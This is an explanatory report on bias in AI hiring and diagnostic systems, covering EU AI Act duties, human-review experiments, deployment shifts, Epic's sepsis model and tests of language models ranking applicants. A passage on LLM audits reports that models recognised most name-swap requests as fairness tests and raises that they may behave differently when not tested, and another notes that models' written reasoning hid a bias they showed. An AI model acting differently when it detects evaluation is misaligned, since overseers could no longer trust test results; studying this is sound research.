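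These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for hiring systems on 2 August 2026, but according to Galdón-Clavell, amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Act generally covers diagnostic software separately, as part of a regulated medical device, and the original text already gave it a year longer. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the Act's tests find bias that other tests miss. The Act sets no numerical limit comparable to the four-fifths rule, so much will depend on which groups and measures each provider chooses.

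Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. To monitor a service like Barcelona's, a provider would need to know whom the analysts searched for, whom they shortlisted and whom the employers hired. But the deployer owns those records, if they exist, and the vendor owns the matching rules. Galdón-Clavell suggests that public agencies address this division by making access to the vendor's documentation and test results a condition of the purchase contract.

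## Do human reviewers correct biased recommendations?

Most employers and hospitals don't let a program decide alone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. A doctor normally makes the final diagnosis. If these reviewers reliably corrected a program's bias, the faults that audits miss would matter much less.

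Correcting bias is hard even for an unprejudiced reviewer. Suppose a program recommends 48% of men and 30% of equally qualified women. Each rejection looks reasonable on its own, because most CVs contain some weakness that could explain it. About 27% of the time, a recruiter who reviews ten men and ten women will see at least as many women as men recommended, so a day's work may show no gap. To correct the bias, the recruiter needs either an independent opinion of every applicant or a running count of recommendations by group.

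To correct a biased ranking, a recruiter has to see the applicants the program ranked low. Someone who reads only the top 50 CVs can drop a weak candidate but can't find a good one ranked 400th. The recruiter also needs time to read the CVs, the authority to overrule the program, and judgment that doesn't share its bias. If the program was trained on managers' prejudiced ratings, those same managers will probably find its low scores for women convincing.

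### Following advice and overriding it

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. In a simple model, a reviewer accepts the program's recommendation in a share a of cases, whatever the applicant's group, and decides alone in the rest. Then

final gap = a × program's gap + (1 − a) × reviewer's own gap

The program in the example has a gap of 18 percentage points. If an unprejudiced recruiter follows it 80% of the time, 14.4 points remain. The recruiter's review reduces the bias, but removes it only if the recruiter ignores the program altogether.

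A better program can make people less careful, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes his research, in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality program to help them.

The opposite problem is *selective overriding*, in which a reviewer overrides the program more readily for some groups than for others. Suppose a fair program recommends 40% of men and 40% of women, and a recruiter then adds 30% of the rejected men but only 10% of the rejected women. The final selection rates are 58% and 46%, an impact ratio of 0.79. The bias comes entirely from the review. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, cites evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that judges have overridden risk scores in ways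 that disadvantaged Black defendants. An organisation can detect this only if it records each override, who made it and whom it affected. Barcelona's job-matching service kept no record of why its analysts chose or rejected people.

### Screening applicants with a biased program

Wilson and colleagues collected usable data from 528 participants recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were qualified White men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose him. Names and memberships of student and cultural societies indicated each candidate's race.

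Participants made their first choice without advice and the next three with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. Some recommendations treated the groups equally, while others favoured one group moderately or exclusively. The researchers based the moderate rates on bias they had measured in three real language models. The table gives the estimates for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

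| Advice | Decisions with more White than non-White candidates | Lower selection rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Recommends only non-White candidates | 9.3% | 0.57 |

The 90% figure is easy to misread. Participants had to fill three places from four qualified people, so the most they could favour either group was two to one. If a share m of decisions have a White majority, then

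selection rate of White candidates = (1 + m) / 2

selection rate of non-White candidates = (2 − m) / 2

With m at 0.904, the rates are 95% and 55%, which gives the table's ratio of 0.58. This is still a large effect, since people who chose almost exactly evenly on their own fell well below the four-fifths threshold when given biased advice. They followed the advice in either direction. When it was moderately biased, their choices didn't differ significantly from the program's.

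The program's recommendations could influence even participants who said they were unimportant. These participants barely changed their choices when the program recommended only White men for well-paid jobs and only non-White men for badly paid ones. When the program did the reverse, their choices shifted by 49 percentage points on average. They may have noticed only the bias that matched a familiar stereotype, but the analysis was exploratory and does not establish this explanation.

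The experiment made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter who sees that the program has rejected an outstanding applicant has a stronger reason to object. The participants weren't recruited as hiring professionals, although those with hiring experience did not choose noticeably differently. But real shortlists often contain several people of similar quality, and a biased recommendation can then decide the result without anyone noticing an error.

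Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which employers often use in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking the test before the screening task increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the program's advice. The test may have changed people's own biases without helping them resist a biased program.

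### Professionals who knew the program discriminated

For the European Commission Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They had first asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and to decide how much of a loan to return. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, acting as an employer or a lender, and earned more by choosing people who had performed well.

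About a third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third had a "generic" program that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" program that didn't use those two features. The researchers told users which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed advice much less closely than Wilson's participants did. Even when the program rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one.

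The AI programs influenced the professionals only weakly, but enough to change who benefited. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program it became a preference for men. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair program did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with a program as without one.

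Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But people can ignore most of a program's advice and still absorb some of its bias. If their own leaning is small, a slight push in the other direction can reverse it.

The payment gave the professionals a reason not to correct the generic program. Most would have earned more by following either program completely, and the generic version matched the applicants' recorded performance more closely than the fair one (91% versus 85% for hiring). The researchers didn't check this on separate data. Employers create a similar conflict when they reward recruiters for results but also expect them to override a program that seems to predict results. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.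 They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the program, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right.

### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

A doctor has more independent evidence than a recruiter, including symptoms, test results and the patient's history. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this evidence was enough for clinicians to correct biased AI recommendations. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients whose lungs were failing, with pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as the possible causes.

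Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another predicted heart failure for overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured map over the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the prediction.

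| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Normal model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by far more than the normal model improved it. Some of the explanations should have revealed the bias. For the model that relied on age, the map highlighted low bone density outside the lungs, which is no sign of pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed the disease in patients who didn't have it. Explanations improved accuracy with the biased models by only about two percentage points. The margin of error runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

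The clinicians saw only three biased predictions, too few to notice a pattern, and had not used the model before. A hospital doctor who used it every day might learn to distrust its diagnoses of older patients. The experiment also measured overall accuracy, not the gap between groups. It shows that clinicians follow this kind of biased advice, but the unequal effect on older or heavier patients has to be inferred from the models' predictions.

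### Does the wording of the advice matter?

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested a change that would cost a hospital very little. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis line. Each caller was worried about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants had to choose between sending medical help and, if the man might become violent, sending the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

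One group had no AI advice. The others saw the output of a biased or an unbiased language model, in one of two forms. The *prescriptive* form was an instruction to call the police or send medical help. The *descriptive* form either flagged a risk of violence or showed no flag.

The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians, where 1 means that race or religion made no difference. At a ratio of 1.54, a clinician with a 30% chance of calling the police for a white man would have about a 40% chance of doing so for an African-American man in the same situation.

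| | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Police recommended or violence flagged, compared with not | – | 2.82 | 0.87 |

Only the instructions produced a statistically significant bias, and the non-experts showed the same pattern. The last row is the best evidence that wording matters, because clinicians followed the biased instructions but disregarded the biased flags, a difference well beyond chance. The results for race are less certain. The plausible range for the flag, 0.76 to 1.65, overlaps with the range for the instruction, so the flag may still have had some effect on Black men.

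Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model (odds ratio 1.57), so flags could preserve some of the benefit of good advice while reducing the harm of bad advice. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because that model raised them implausibly often. If so, a biased model that raised flags less often might have had more influence. The study also tested decisions about calling the police, not diagnoses, and nobody has shown that "high risk of pneumonia" is safer wording than "treat for pneumonia".

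### Where review has helped

The most favourable evidence comes from recruiters at work. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya is employed. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, a program has first shown them 100 suggestions, which they may use or skip. The table shows the rate at which women were chosen divided by the rate for men, averaged over 27 months.

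| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Program alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.85 |
| – people they contacted from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – people they then found by searching | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters who used the program contacted a more balanced group than the program would have chosen alone, and a slightly more balanced group than recruiters who did not use it.

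The evidence for that last claim is weak because recruiters chose when to skip the suggestions, partly according to the industry and the difficulty of the job. The program's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them. The average for all vacancies was 0.70, so the ratio for the skipped ones must have been about 0.68. Those vacancies were therefore already less favourable to women by 0.03 before recruiters acted, which could account for most of the 0.04 difference between the two groups of recruiters.

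The evidence that recruiters improved on the program's suggestions is more convincing, because both sets of choices were for the same vacancies. Recruiters' picks from the list had a ratio of 0.79, against 0.71 for the program's top suggestions. The platform hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters probably judged the CVs differently from the program rather than adding women to balance the list. They also had time and alternatives that Wilson's participants lacked, as they viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and searched the database for others.

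The comparison doesn't account for qualifications, and Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, so even equal ratios would not prove that the choices were fair. A portal with many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, could have a ratio below 1 without any bias. But the mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation, because men also had the advantage within most of the 87 job categories.

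Green's article includes two further pieces of evidence in favour of review. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff who screened reports of child maltreatment were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. The staff had other information about each family, so they could recognise when a score didn't fit. Such a fault is easier to spot than a small, consistent reduction in one group's scores.

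Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on incorrect AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the program's. This protects a reviewer's independent opinion, but it takes time. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified CV. At that pace, judging all 2,404 applicants for an average pymetrics position would take 40 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. Judging first is more practical in radiology, where a doctor may read every scan anyway.

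### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, for the reasons these experiments illustrate. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes him as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

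His second objection is that such rules make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that doubts whether a program is fair can adopt it anyway, because a person will have the final say. If the program then harms someone, the vendor can point out that the program only gave advice, and the agency can blame the employee who accepted it. The employee did not choose the program and had no realistic chance of detecting its bias.

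This could also happen outside government. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer who says recruiters make their own decisions may avoid the audit requirement, even if the recruiters nearly always agree with the software.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public could then examine the agency's plan and reject it. This approach accommodates both the favourable and the unfavourable evidence on human review, since an agency whose staff do catch errors could show that. Green's approach is harder to apply to private employers, which have no comparable duty to seek public approval.

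None of the experiments tested the legitimising effect, which is an argument about how organisations behave. Testing it would mean finding out whether agencies adopt worse programs when a rule requires human review. The first objection has much better support, although the Jobindex results show that it doesn't hold for every kind of review.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is partly meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. *Better together*, an analysis of oversight and fairness under the Act, also treats correcting AI bias as a purpose of human oversight.

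The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. The article explicitly requires them to remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a recommendation and stop the system. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's testing requirements, these duties do not yet apply to hiring systems.

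The experiments suggest that meeting these conditions may not be enough. The Italian and German professionals knew that the generic program could lead them to discriminate, yet their choices still shifted towards its recommendations. Coloured maps did not help most clinicians interpret a biased prediction. Participants in all the experiments were free to reject the advice, so a formal power to override does little when reviewers see no reason to use it. A stop button is useful when a system fails visibly, but a program that marks every woman down by one point appears to be working normally.

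Article 14 allows better arrangements because it requires measures that suit the system and its risks, not a particular kind of review. A provider could show flags instead of instructions, or hide a score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion. A deployer could count recommendations and overrides by group and assign someone to check the totals, which would reveal patterns that are not visible in individual cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the Commission researchers' results as a reason to go beyond human checks of individual suggestions. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the American CV experiment, also argues that rules requiring a human in the process are not enough.

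## What goes wrong when a system is used outside the purpose or place it was built for?

A program can treat two groups equally where its developer tested it and unequally somewhere else, although nobody has changed the program. The false negative rate for a group shows why:

false negative rate = P(score below threshold | truly positive, group)

The developer sets only the rule that turns a person's features into a score. The deployer's setting determines which people the system scores, what equipment records their features, what counts as "truly positive", and what happens to anyone below the threshold. A change in any of these can cause *deployment bias*.

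A tool may work less well on people unlike those it was developed or validated on. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, warns that a tool validated on adults may misclassify lesions in children, and that automated measurements developed on one population may distort growth assessments in another. Suppose a tool flags any baby smaller than 90% of the babies in its training data. In a population whose babies are on average 0.3 standard deviations smaller, it will flag about 16% of them instead of 10%, and many of the extra babies flagged may be healthy. Where babies are larger by the same amount, it will flag about 6% and may miss some who are growing too slowly.

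Moving a program to a new place or changing its equipment can increase its errors more for one group than for another. Suppose a program flags patients who score at least 0.5, and misses 10 of 100 ill patients in each of two groups. Another 5 ill patients in group A and 20 in group B score between 0.5 and 0.6. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1, the program will miss 15 patients in group A and 30 in group B, because more of group B's patients were just above the threshold. This can happen even if the program stays at the same hospital. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* points out that scanner software, imaging protocols and the mix of patients change over time at a single site.

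Using a system for a new purpose changes what counts as truly positive. Impact Pro's scores were roughly calibrated for cost, and the bias appeared when hospitals used them to judge who was ill.

Bias can grow when a system takes on a new role in a decision. Suppose a program misses 10% of men's tumours and 20% of women's. If a doctor also reads every scan and finds four out of five of the missed tumours, the final miss rates are 2% and 4%. If the hospital later saves time by having doctors read only the flagged scans, the rates return to 10% and 20%, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10. An employer makes a similar change when it goes from using scores to decide which CVs to read first to rejecting everyone below a cut-off. The role can also change without anyone choosing to change it, if reviewers come to accept nearly every recommendation.

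### Fairness corrections that fail at other hospitals

Radiology allows the most direct test of moving a system to a new place, because researchers can run one program on images from several hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 versions of a chest X-ray program on images from Boston. They varied the diagnosis, the training method, its settings and the characteristic (age, race, sex, or race and sex together) across which they wanted equal error rates. They then tested the versions on five other image collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

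The study looked for *demographic shortcuts*, which are signs of a patient's age, sex or race that a program uses in place of signs of disease. To measure how much of this information a program had extracted from an image, the researchers froze the program and trained a new final stage to predict the patient's group. Programs whose new stage predicted the group more accurately tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease (correlations of 0.59 to 0.82), as one would expect if the programs used shortcuts.

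Some invented numbers show why a shortcut can work in one hospital and fail in the next. Suppose that 20% of older patients and 5% of younger patients at the first hospital have an enlarged heart. An ambiguous image is three times as likely to come from an ill patient as from a healthy one, so

odds of illness after seeing the image = 3 × odds before seeing it

At the first hospital, an older patient with this image has a 43% chance of being ill, and a younger one has a 14% chance. A program that has learned to recognise age will estimate both correctly. At a second hospital, 10% of both older and younger patients have the condition, so the correct figure is 25% for everyone with this image. The program still gives 43% and 14%. With a threshold of 20%, it will miss every ill younger patient with this image.

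Yang and colleagues tried several corrections. Some gave more weight to groups that had few images or on which the program performed poorly, and others trained the program to discard information that would reveal a patient's group. On the Boston images, an uncorrected program's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The best corrections closed this gap without much loss of accuracy. For the label "no finding", however, versions with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as one would expect from the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues.

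The versions that were most accurate in Boston were usually the most accurate in the other collections. Fairness was much less predictable. In eight of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic that the researchers examined, the versions with the smallest gaps in Boston also tended to have the smallest gaps elsewhere. The relationship was weak in three combinations. In the other five it was reversed, so choosing the fairest version in Boston would have meant choosing one of the less fair versions for other hospitals.

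One uncorrected program shows how a gap opens. At Stanford it wrongly labelled ill men and ill women "no finding" at almost the same rate. The researchers then tested it in Boston, and

new gap = old gap + (change in women's rate − change in men's rate)

The move harmed both groups, but women much more. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

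Corrections may fail to transfer because they are tailored to the first hospital. For example, if women's images there were slightly blurred, a correction might raise women's scores to compensate. At a hospital with sharp images, the higher scores would cause false alarms. The study did not test this explanation.

The researchers did find a better way to choose a version. Across 42 tests at other sites, versions that retained the least information about patients' groups had smaller gaps, on average, than versions chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. But only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the evidence about race comes only from moving versions from Boston to Stanford. Discarding group information can also do harm when it is medically relevant. In the bowel cancer study, for example, using patients' race improved calibration.

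Later work supports checking the threshold at each hospital, since Lotfinia and colleagues found larger race gaps in false alarms in Boston than at Stanford. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added generated images of under-represented conditions and groups to the training data, and reported that this made programs fairer in new settings. A hospital would still have to test such a program on its own patients. Yang and colleagues note that the FDA doesn't require developers to test a program at outside hospitals.

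### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a program that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the program, which applied the same fixed formula in all of them.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies covering 922,754 people and found a much lower AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that results ranged between hospitals from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

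Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the original program did poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a feature. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the program was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. Hospitals also differ in how readily their doctors prescribe antibiotics.

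These results show that a developer's tests at three sites can fail to predict how well a program will work at another. They don't show group bias, because none of the figures compares groups. A program that performs badly for everyone may be useless, but that doesn't make it unfair. It would put a group at a disadvantage if it failed mostly at the hospitals that treat that group, or if it missed more of the group's cases within each hospital.

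Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had trained it this way.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients' share of visits | 15% | 5% | 66% | 43% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
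| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version outperformed it at every one. But a hospital still can't rely on another hospital's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its cases. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

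The differences between sites did not disadvantage Black patients in this sample, because the program had its highest AUCs at the sites where Black patients made up the largest shares of visits. Four sites are too few to establish a general pattern, and the program seems to do better at hospitals where sepsis appears soon after arrival.

Wong and colleagues also compared groups within each site. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but otherwise they found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. This is reassuring but limited, because they compared AUCs and typical scores, not the share of each group's cases that the program missed at the threshold. Some groups were also small; only 53 of Oregon's 2,326 sepsis visits were by Black patients.

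The last row of the table points to a gap that the comparison could not have found. The program is unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If staff take longer to test one group, that group spends more time without a usable score. This is worth checking because Chang and colleagues found a small racial gap in blood counts in Boston.

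### Language models as applicant rankers

Epic at least designed its program to detect sepsis. When an employer asks a general-purpose language model to rank applicants, nobody has trained the model to predict who will succeed in that employer's jobs. The employer sets the model's purpose by writing the instructions, and so takes over much of the developer's role.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, published an influential early test. They used three models that make an embedding, or list of numbers, for a whole document instead of a single word. To rank résumés for a vacancy, they compared each résumé's list, a, with the job description's list, b:

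similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers put names associated with Black or White men or women on 554 real résumés. They compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and selected the 10% most similar to each description. Testing three models on each of the nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for sex.

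In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found that White names had a significantly higher selection rate in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In tests comparing Black men's names with White men's, Black men's names never did better. These are percentages of tests, so they don't mean that the models chose a White applicant 85% of the time. A small but consistent difference in selection rates could produce the same percentages.

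The results also depended on how common the names were. The researchers chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the American population. When they matched the names' frequencies differently, the race that the models favoured in most tests could change. Some of the preference may therefore have been for familiar names, which makes the cause less certain but would not help a real applicant with an unfamiliar name. The models were also general-purpose, and the researchers acknowledge in Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025) that nobody had adapted them to hiring.

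Tests of chatbot-style models have since produced very different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications for real entry-level vacancies. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the White applicant alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443, so

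gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

None of the later models significantly favoured White or male applicants.

| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Sex gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White applicants | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | none detected | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black applicants | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black applicants | 0.18 for women |
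| GPT-5.4-mini | none detected | none detected |

Gao and colleagues think developers' adjustments to the models after initial training first reversed the old preference and then moved it towards zero. This explanation fits the OpenAI models, but the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

A model that shows little bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models short prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then kept the instruction but added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always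 in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

A gap of a few percentage points matters more when the employer is more selective. If a model recommends 40% of one group and 37% of another, the impact ratio is 0.93. If it recommends 5% and 2%, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 0.40.

More recent models show smaller differences or none. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The shortlisting rates of Black and White applicants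 differed by 0.2 percentage points.

The study also raises a doubt about name-swapping in general. When the models saw four identical applications under different names, they ranked them all equal. The models were then asked what the request was for, and 89% of their answers described it, without any hint, as a test of fairness or bias. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so Vohra and Ravikiran also used disguised sets, in which the candidates differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at every quality level. Only 2% of answers described these as fairness tests, and the models still showed no significant racial preference.

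They favoured whoever came first in the list by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any they showed for race or sex. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically and surnames differ between groups, such a preference could create a gap between those groups.

Models can still favour men when they are asked a different question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by between 1% and 3%. Much of this gap was a response to wording, since the researchers had also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they used identical descriptions on 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns raised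 the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Employers' own systems may behave differently. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested an embedding model adapted to match candidates with jobs. Adding details about sex, age, language, disability or place of residence barely changed who reached the shortlist, although some candidates' ranks moved enough to give borderline results. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a recruitment company, and the test used only 100 invented candidates and five jobs.

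The conflicting results make more sense if bias depends on the model, the question and the rest of the prompt together. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a name to a résumé raised the score in some models and lowered it in others. A published test of one model is therefore weak evidence about an employer's system if the employer uses different instructions or a newer version. Name-swapping tests also miss bias caused by details that are the same in both versions of a résumé. If a model marks down career breaks, it may disadvantage women as a group even though it gives "Emily" and "Ryan" the same score for the same résumé. None of these tests measures whether the highest-ranked people would be good at the job.

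### How today's decisions become tomorrow's training data

A system in use also helps produce the records its successor will learn from. Suppose that 60% of graduates from any college would succeed in a certain job, and that an employer has hired five graduates of a little-known college. There is a 32% chance that two or fewer of them succeed. If that happens, and the employer's program recommends only graduates of colleges with a recorded success rate of at least 50%, it will stop recommending graduates of this college. The employer then hires nobody else from there, so it gets no new records that could correct the estimate.

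If all five succeed instead, the employer hires more people from the college and the recorded rate falls towards 60%, correcting the overestimate. A college with 500 previous hires runs almost no risk of dropping below 50% by chance. Bad luck can therefore permanently exclude a small group. The exploring program that Li and colleagues designed avoids this by sometimes choosing people for whom its predictions are uncertain.

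In hospitals, an alert can lead doctors to create the label that later makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture (a test for infection) and antibiotics. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 infected patients. The program raises an alert for 80 patients in group A and 50 in group B, and doctors investigate everyone with an alert and half of the others.

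| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 100 |
| Infected with an alert | 80 | 50 |
| Infections that reach the records | 90 | 75 |
| True miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| Miss rate according to the records | 11% | 33% |

The records make the program look better than it is for both groups and make the gap between them look smaller than it is. A new version trained on these records would also have the selective labels problem.

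Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. But the old alerts could also have affected the earlier records, so a steady rate doesn't rule out a feedback loop that began years before. They did not examine whether alerts changed the records more for some groups than for others.

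### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations, includes the claim that a hiring system learns from past decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

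So far the court has ruled on which claims may go ahead. It has not found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

| Issue | What the applicants allege | Workday's answer | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal results | The tools disproportionately harm Black people, women, people over 40 and disabled people | The tools assess qualifications | The claim may proceed |
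| Intent | Workday meant to discriminate | It denies wrongdoing | The judge rejected this claim |
| Training data | The AI learns from employers' existing staff | It disputes this | No finding |
| Control | Automated screening led to rejections | Customers decide how to sort, review and reject applicants | No finding |

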